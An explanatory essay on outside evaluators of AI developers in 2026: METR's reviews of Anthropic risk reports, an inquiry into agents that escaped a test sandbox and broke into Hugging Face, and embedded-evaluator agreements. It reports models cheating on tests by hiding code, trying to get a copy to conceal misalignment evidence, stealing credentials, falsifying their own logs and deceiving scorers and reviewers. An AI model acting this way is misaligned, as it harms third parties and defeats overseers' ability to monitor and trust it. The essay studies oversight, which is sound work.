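Five days later METR published a review of Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk, and that this would also hold for future models within a defined scope. It described the work as practice for obligations Anthropic might later take on, and Anthropic released METR's review alongside an internal one. The field is small, and the report had an old, indirect tie to METR through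 Holden Karnofsky, one of its four main authors, whose former organization, Coefficient Giving, had supported METR's parent in 2022.

### When the conclusion was right and the argument was not

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report during the process, so METR (2026) wrote separate reviews of the February 11 version and the one it received on March 3. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) said Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. An automated summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur lists two main disagreements: METR worried that evaluation awareness had weakened Anthropic's alignment tests, and that some misaligned behavior might have gone undetected.

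METR was much harsher in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this, and gave several reasons:

- Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used its models. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the answer options.
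- People answer such questions badly. In METR's trial of programmers, for example, they thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.
- Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a negative one.
- Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Six months later METR found a speedup of about this kind at Anthropic.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said it would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. It agreed because more evidence had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Much of this evidence did not exist in February, when Anthropic released the model with a public argument that METR considered inadequate. METR gave better reasons for the same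 conclusion three months later.

Anthropic prepared changes to its Risk Report, but they did not satisfy METR. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) repeats that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol included details that a single number would have left out. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the secret tests.

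The table gives METR's three estimates. The last column compares each with the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 about four and a half months earlier.

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No growth |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 7 to 8 weeks |
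| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable | A month or less |

For example, 270 hours is 22.5 times as long as 12 hours. That takes about four and a half doublings, or one a month.

A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure might have thought AI progress had stalled, because Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that this score was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Someone might have concluded from the 270-hour figure alone that AI could suddenly do almost seven weeks of a person's work, and an average of the three figures would have been no better.

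The figures differ so much because METR's curve depends on a model's failures on long tasks. If METR counts cheating on those tasks as success, few failures remain to lower the curve, and the estimate rises sharply. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also thought the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks could affect how often the model cheated.

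METR called none of the figures robust, but it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It was therefore more confident in its judgment about risk than in its own main test, and part of that confidence depended on numbers the developer supplied.

The cheating was also a finding about the model's behavior. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR praised OpenAI for monitoring its internal use of AI, sharing incidents and not training the model's chain of thought to look good.

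This argument is reasonable up to a point, but a company that catches clumsy cheating may still miss a model that hides its actions well. METR acknowledged that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It said an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not settle the question without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

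### The autumn reviews of Anthropic

METR published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model. In October it reviewed the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their review relatively lightweight because they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the August report's methodology but affirmed that risk was low.

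Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes. METR had better terms in November, but Anthropic redacted that work heavily, which made it harder to check. How much a developer redacts seems to depend at least as much on what the evaluator has seen as on the contract.

METR's most consequential disagreement with a developer was in its November review. Anthropic has set an early warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all its internal AI development, according to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI). Anthropic said in August that it did not believe its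 models had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold."

METR's companion assessment shows why METR said only "plausible." METR estimated that Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmark scores, had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A factor of 2, which would mean two years of progress in one, is well inside that range.

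It also matters whether the threshold counts the whole speedup or only the part AI caused. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI caused about 80% of it. On the central estimate, AI alone would then have raised the rate to:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times

The same calculation gives about 2.4 times at the top of the interval. Anthropic could have been above or below the threshold by October, and METR was judging models from July.

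METR's staff described the result in different ways. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, said that on her reading of Anthropic's policy and the METR report, the threshold had already been crossed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which suggests that METR was not looking for this result.

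METR also treated survey evidence consistently. In May, it doubted a survey that made Anthropic's models look less risky. In November, when Anthropic's staff reported that AI was helping them dramatically, METR warned that these answers were hard to interpret too.

| METR's 2026 report | Main access | Conclusion | Strongest criticism | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report (March) | Unredacted report and other materials | Risk low | Evaluation awareness may have weakened Anthropic's tests | Anthropic revised the report |
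| February risk report, automated research (May) | Extra non-public materials | Risk very low | Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion | Anthropic prepared changes, which METR still found inadequate |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Final and railfree versions, chain of thought, questionnaire | Cannot fully automate AI research | No robust time horizon | OpenAI approved the post |
| August risk report, misalignment (October) | The internal risk report only | Risk low | Doubts about methodology | Anthropic suggested minor changes |
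| August risk report, automated research (November) | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Risk low | Early warning threshold plausibly crossed | A co-founder agreed with many conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis |

### Which criticisms are common

METR most often criticizes the limits of the tests. Examples are its doubts about GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and the worries about evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. Developers can accept such criticism fairly easily because it doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing, but it can still bring them bad publicity. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* called the cheating the key finding.

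METR disagrees with developers' reasoning mostly in its reviews of their risk reports, where its task is to judge the argument. These disagreements are the best evidence in this record that METR will contradict a company. But Anthropic could accept METR's objections in May without withdrawing a model, because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Accepting METR's November finding would have greater consequences, because crossing the threshold would mean that the precautions Anthropic had promised were already due.

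Criticism of a company's conduct is less common. METR reported the miscounted survey answer as a problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, and did not suggest the error was deliberate. METR staff also found weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents at both companies. At Anthropic, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking a subset of these systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR disclosed in March 2026. The most serious examples come from work on incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator that receives a model and a questionnaire has little chance to observe how a company behaves, so the rarity of this criticism doesn't show that evaluators are afraid to make it.

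The rarest criticism is advice not to release a model, and the only clear case among the reports discussed here is Apollo's advice on an early version of Claude Opus 4. METR had no obvious reason to give such advice after finding the risk low, and its reviews of risk reports came out long after the models were in use. An evaluator that wanted to stop a launch would have to object before release, when its draft is usually still confidential.

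### How developers summarized the findings

METR said GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published 13 days later, said none of the new models reached the High threshold. This is a stronger claim, because the High threshold is lower. The two statements are compatible, but METR's summary did not endorse OpenAI's claim, although a reader who knew only that METR had tested the model could easily have assumed it did.

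OpenAI also called the safeguards for this launch its "most robust yet," although SecureBio had found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer high-risk biology prompts than the best performers. Both could be right, since OpenAI was comparing itself with its own past and SecureBio was comparing it with other developers. But someone who read only OpenAI's statement would not learn that it was behind some of them.

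Anthropic often publishes the full review, which limits how much its own summary can mislead. In the opening paragraph of its 2025 sabotage announcement, the company gave its conclusion and noted that METR had reviewed the report, but did not describe METR's opinion. Readers could find that opinion in the published review.

Sam McCandlish's response to METR's November work was more selective. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He repeated METR's view that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, and its warning that progress could accelerate further. But he said it was hard to know exactly how large the speedup was, and he left out METR's estimate that progress had doubled. He also omitted its finding about the threshold, though he said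 Anthropic would soon report where it stood against its safety policy.

METR's estimate differed less from Anthropic's than these omissions suggest. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had already estimated the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in its card for a Haiku model. METR reached 1.9 by including newer models that Anthropic had not released. The companies and METR often agree on the measurements but disagree about what should follow from them.

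### Missing reports and missing drafts

METR lists 12 model evaluations done in partnership with developers, all involving OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The list has no Anthropic model for more than 17 months between Claude 3.7 in April 2025 and Opus 5.5, though METR reviewed several of the company's risk reports in that time. It also has no OpenAI model between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol the following June, a period in which OpenAI released at least four. METR may not have been invited, may have been busy or may have done work it could not publish. The list doesn't show which, so readers can't use it to tell how often an evaluator's unfavorable findings stayed private.

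METR said of both its October review of Anthropic and its GPT-5.6 Sol post that the developer's comments had not changed its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this because it did not publish the drafts. Even the drafts would not show criticisms that an evaluator had left out from the start because they did not seem worth the trouble.

The unredacted November assessment that METR gave Anthropic was about 100 pages long. The blogger thezvi argued that Congress should want to see the full report, and supported journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

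## What can outsiders find out when they investigate an incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness. AI agents running on the two models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, they got into parts of its production systems, took credentials and downloaded private code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

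### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a single joint inquiry. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, took part under a contract with METR. The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* is therefore wrong to mention a separate investigation by Redwood.

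The three had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, starting on the evening of July 29. OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps, bringing the total to six days. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. That selection probably included too few of the agents that took no part in the break-in. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the main message board where they coordinated, which returned 1,196 transcripts.

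The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

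The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They needed the models to go through the 1,300 transcripts because nobody could have read them in time. Many were several million tokens long. Even at an average of one million tokens, the transcripts would contain about a billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them.

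Wijk and colleagues therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, and checked what they could by hand. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. An attacking agent had written an innocent description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the agent reviewing the change did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators never caught GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

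Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study," which is fair. But without AI help, the investigators could have read only a tiny part of the material. They could have used another company's model for a second reading, though OpenAI would have had to trust a competitor's model with its raw transcripts.

### What the agents were trying to do

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Some took part even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assignment.

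Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they thought it would check whether they had obtained the test's answers legitimately. Early news reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but the investigators found that the agents had worked out how to produce them within hours of finding the message board. As the investigators understood it, OpenAI had not built the legitimacy check into its version of the test, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

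The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of which were small experiments.

The agents' motive matters for deciding what to fix. If they had only wanted the answers, OpenAI could have protected the answers better. But agents that go to this much trouble to deceive a scorer might also try to deceive the people who supervise them.

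### What OpenAI said about itself

OpenAI and the outside investigators published separate reports on August 26. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares OpenAI's 37-page technical report with the investigators' 91-page one. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

The two accounts differ most on motive. OpenAI's technical report said that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and described the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal those solutions. But *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI blog post from the same day, also said that many agents kept attacking after they had the answer because they were worried about the scorer. The blog post partly supports the outsiders' account, which contradicts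 the technical report's explanation.

The outsiders also added detail about the agents' prompt, which Forlini noted OpenAI had left out of its report. Wijk and colleagues did not settle every question about the prompt, but they reported that it clearly instructed agents to use only the intended weakness and told them that other methods would fail. The agents therefore had not simply misunderstood a vague assignment.

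OpenAI revealed more about its own mistakes than the outsiders did:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On July 5, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system. The leaders handling the problem did not grasp the significance of the message board, and cybersecurity tests resumed two days later.
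- OpenAI had software that monitors models' chains of thought, but it was not running on these tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) based its account of the missed warnings on OpenAI's own report. OpenAI deserves credit for admitting them, but the outside investigators had no chance to look for other missed warnings. They also could not check OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had retained CrowdStrike to assist its own lawyers.

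### How the inquiry compares with METR's proposal

METR had published a proposal for such investigations on July 28, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading these investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in its Frontier Risk Report, so the proposal was meant for more than a single unusual case.

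The proposal covers what the agents did and why. The first subject includes how their reasoning changed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they might have done something worse. The second includes whether training had rewarded similar behavior and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause.

| What METR proposed | What the inquiry had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had locked away the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
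| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Tracing the behavior to its origins in training | Outside the scope |
| Testing whether agents would do something worse | Outside the scope |
| Judging the planned fixes | Outside the scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

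The inquiry also did not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. The public therefore learned a lot about what happened, but little about why the models had become willing to do it or whether they would do it again. METR's proposal allows for narrower first investigations that establish basic facts quickly. The inquiry did well by that standard, since the report came out about six weeks after the attack ended.

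OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, June 26 to July 13. This left out the earliest message boards, in May, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The end date also weakened the evidence about events within those dates. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained powers that could have let them edit it. The investigators thought major changes were unlikely, but they had no transcripts from that day to check.

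At OpenAI's request, the investigators also examined whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehavior. It had, because 30% to 40% of the target programs, by the estimate of the test's creators, cannot be broken into as intended. The question was reasonable, but the answer also gave OpenAI a partial excuse.

Readers of the public report saw less of the evidence than OpenAI did. The private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used, which anyone who suspects that training caused the behavior would want to see.

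### The three dismissals

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said nobody had told him what he did wrong or put anything in writing. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added, "talking to METR was my job." He believed he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

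Balesni said OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang wrote that OpenAI had fired her over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

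OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said in a public statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, 2026). KJZZ reported that OpenAI also said the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

These accounts overlap more than they seem to. OpenAI said the violations went "beyond" work with an outside group, which implies that some of them involved that work. This fits what Korbak and Balesni say they were told. The two sides disagree about whether Korbak and Balesni did anything wrong, and whether this was why OpenAI fired them.

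OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. The three have given their own versions of the conversations, but Korbak says he has no written explanation to show. It is also not established that METR received anything it should not have, and METR, which would know what Korbak told it, declined to comment. Wang's case may have had little to do with the other two.

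OpenAI had promised outside evaluators more access only weeks earlier, so the timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove a motive. Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and announced a new assessment by METR in November.

### Why evaluators need employees who can talk

The dispute could make investigations harder whichever side is right. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to request data, and they relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had compiled it.

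If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI employees can lose their jobs for helping an evaluator even when that is their assignment. If OpenAI's is right, two experienced researchers either did not understand or ignored the limits. In either case, their former colleagues don't know what the two allegedly said. An employee who is unsure whether an answer is allowed gains little by giving it and could be fired. The safest choice is to answer only the exact question, but useful clues are often things the evaluator did not know to ask about.

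In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, quoted by thezvi, the three asked the company to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Clear rules would also protect OpenAI's secrets, since employees would know what to withhold. Written permission for a particular investigation would be even better, because an employee could check it before speaking.

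### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic engaged METR to investigate attacks by Anthropic's models during external cybersecurity tests. According to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Anthropic promised to let employees share confidential information with METR, which can also read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The first agreement, announced on September 9, runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it.

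SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reported that the inquiry covers all four incidents Anthropic had disclosed. METR could therefore look for a pattern, which it could not do at OpenAI. It could also test Anthropic's reading of the evidence. For example, Anthropic is less worried about the attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 than about the other three, partly because the model tried to quit the task eight times before doing any harm. But the model considered in only 1% of its reasoning passages that its target might belong to an uninvolved third party, and an outsider might give that more weight.

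METR's list of updates included no report on these incidents and no mention of an extension as of its November 5 entry, eight weeks and a day after Anthropic announced the agreement. METR may still have been investigating, writing its report or discussing redactions with Anthropic.

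## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

An outside evaluator usually sees only what a company sends it. An embedded evaluator works in the company's offices and on its computers for weeks or months, and can follow a clue from one internal record to the next. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work this way, but the terms they have since agreed to differ widely.

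### What the companies promised

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic on September 12 to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." He gave the team three jobs:

- It would verify that the company followed its own safety practices and commitments.
- It would report incidents.
- It would help assess the alignment of models, including the training that produces them.

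The first job of embedded evaluators is auditing, which evaluators had mostly not done before. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that embedded evaluators, whom he described as permanent, could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts."

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the same day. He endorsed giving outside evaluators employee-like access and promised that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

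That month, evaluators issued an open letter setting out minimum conditions for such access. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Reuters reported that the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide, evaluators also want embedded teams to have no other significant business with the company they assess.

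In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, Reuters reported. For experiments on unreleased models, it also asked for the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, that an employee studying similar questions would have, according to Mother Jones.

Anthropic and OpenAI had each already let evaluators in for three weeks, on strict terms. METR (2026) disclosed that a METR staff member at Anthropic wrote a 26-page report for the company, and that only some METR staff could read even a redacted version. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site, and that the devices it issued them never left the building. The evaluators found weaknesses in both companies' monitoring of AI agents, but the public learned few details.

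### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. It also described three tiers of access for outside evaluators:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations with whatever access Anthropic provides, and need its approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier.
2. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact some information, and the evaluator can challenge the redactions in public.
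3. The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. Only METR has reached it.

METR's team has desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged communications or the architecture of the models, though CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that only "certain" architecture details are excluded. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it generally tries to share architecture details when they are really needed, after an internal review.

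Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so without revealing what is missing. METR and Redwood had no such right at OpenAI that summer.

Under these terms, METR could say publicly in its November reports on Anthropic that the company had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. An evaluator that needed approval might not have been able to say so. But Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. A category such as training methods can look narrow in a contract and still cover most of what outsiders would need to check a conclusion about how fast a company is advancing.

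Anthropic has set four requirements for its evaluators, according to Clubic. They need deep expertise, including an understanding of how a model might fake good behavior in a test. They need to be independent, with no shares in Anthropic and no financial or operational dependence on it. They also need access that extends to training and safeguards, and the freedom to publish.

SecureBio does not yet have that freedom. Anthropic says newer partners must first show that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. This requirement makes sense for an unknown organization but is harder to justify for an established specialist like SecureBio.

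### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16, about nine weeks after Altman's pledge. It gave each of them a different job, according to announcements quoted by thezvi:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behavior, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
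- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including behavior that OpenAI's own tests missed. It can sample checkpoints and read records of the model's attempts. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement about its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. The two organizations plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more access and information about how test results affect decisions to release a model.
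- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, though it will also publish some.

METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the training run OpenAI selected. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment, and METR had also asked to analyze internal incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI that week, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. An assessment of one training run would probably miss most such incidents.

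Apollo's agreement has the most detailed published rules on contact with staff. OpenAI has approved a list of employees whom Apollo can interview, and assessors can ask to speak to more people. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore could not raise a concern through Apollo without managers knowing. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, two of whom said the company had objected to how they communicated with outside safety groups.

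Apollo cannot publish a claim just because an employee made it in an approved interview. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for two weeks, Apollo must either confirm this independently, for example from the system's logs, or get a formal statement from OpenAI that it is true, called an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

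This rule protects OpenAI from a claim based on one employee's faulty memory, and the right to disclose a refusal lets readers see when OpenAI is stonewalling. The arrangement works less well when Apollo cannot get the logs, because readers would then learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something but might never learn what the engineer said.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It plans to publish two reports covering its methods, its conclusions and any questions it could not assess. Transluce faces a stricter limit because it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders have the least chance of checking.

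### The two companies compared

Going by the companies' and evaluators' own announcements, the arrangements answer the five questions about independence as follows:

| Question | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which in many cases also approves each team member |
| Who pays? | METR's donors | METR takes no payment; Apollo generally asks for market rates; OpenAI offers all outside assessors compensation |
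| Who controls access? | Anthropic, which gives METR roughly what its own risk teams have, with listed exceptions | OpenAI, which agrees a separate scope with each assessor |
| Who controls publication? | METR, subject to narrow redactions it can dispute publicly | The assessors, after OpenAI redacts confidential information; Transluce cannot report on internal-only models |
| What ties do staff have? | No shares in Anthropic; METR has hired from Anthropic | Apollo excludes staff with a financial interest; one of its founding members later worked at OpenAI |

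Anthropic's terms are better than OpenAI's on access and publication, but no better on who chooses the evaluator. OpenAI's one advantage is that it has brought in several specialists at once. If Apollo and METR both examine misaligned behavior in OpenAI's training, one may catch what the other misses. At Anthropic, METR is the only evaluator with comparable access.

### Evaluators with other business

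In September Anthropic named Faculty, an AI company that Accenture bought in 2026, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's work will include simulated attacks on Anthropic's models and tests of their alignment and safeguards. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report its findings.

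Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for this first phase, which is hard to reconcile with its own requirement that evaluators not depend on it financially. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic, and each company has committed to investing at least $1 billion in safety work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* says the money is for developing new safeguards. Spread evenly over the five years that Clubic gives, each company's commitment comes to at least $200 million a year, compared with the $71 million in total that METR raised in its record fundraising.

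By the standard Tom's Guide described, Accenture should not be an embedded evaluator at Anthropic while it has this much other business there. A harsh report from Faculty, which Accenture owns, could damage a partnership worth far more to Accenture than the evaluation. Faculty may also test safeguards that Accenture helped build.

Accenture's size gives it some advantages. Losing Anthropic would not threaten its survival, whereas losing a major client might threaten a small evaluator's. It can also hire and train many more people than the nonprofits can. But the managers who run the Anthropic partnership will still want to keep it, and Faculty is part of the same company. Anthropic could reduce the problem by paying through an independent fund, as it says it would prefer in the long term, but Accenture would still have its other business with Anthropic.

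Goodfire's position at OpenAI is even less clear. A company that debugs a training run is helping to build the model, so if it then reports publicly on that run, it is partly judging its own work. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. That suggests Goodfire values its independence, but its owners still have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because it might one day make a very large offer.

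OpenAI is fairly open about this, saying that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but it would be more accurate to call it a contractor and count three independent assessors instead of four.

### Too few people and too little time

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Those banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and draw on decades of established practice. Krell expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents.

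A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a serious problem has left traces in three of a company's 100,000 relevant documents. Six people who each read 20 documents a day for 50 working days will read 6,000 of them, or 6%. If they choose documents at random, the chance that they see at least one of the three is:

1 − 0.94³ ≈ 17%

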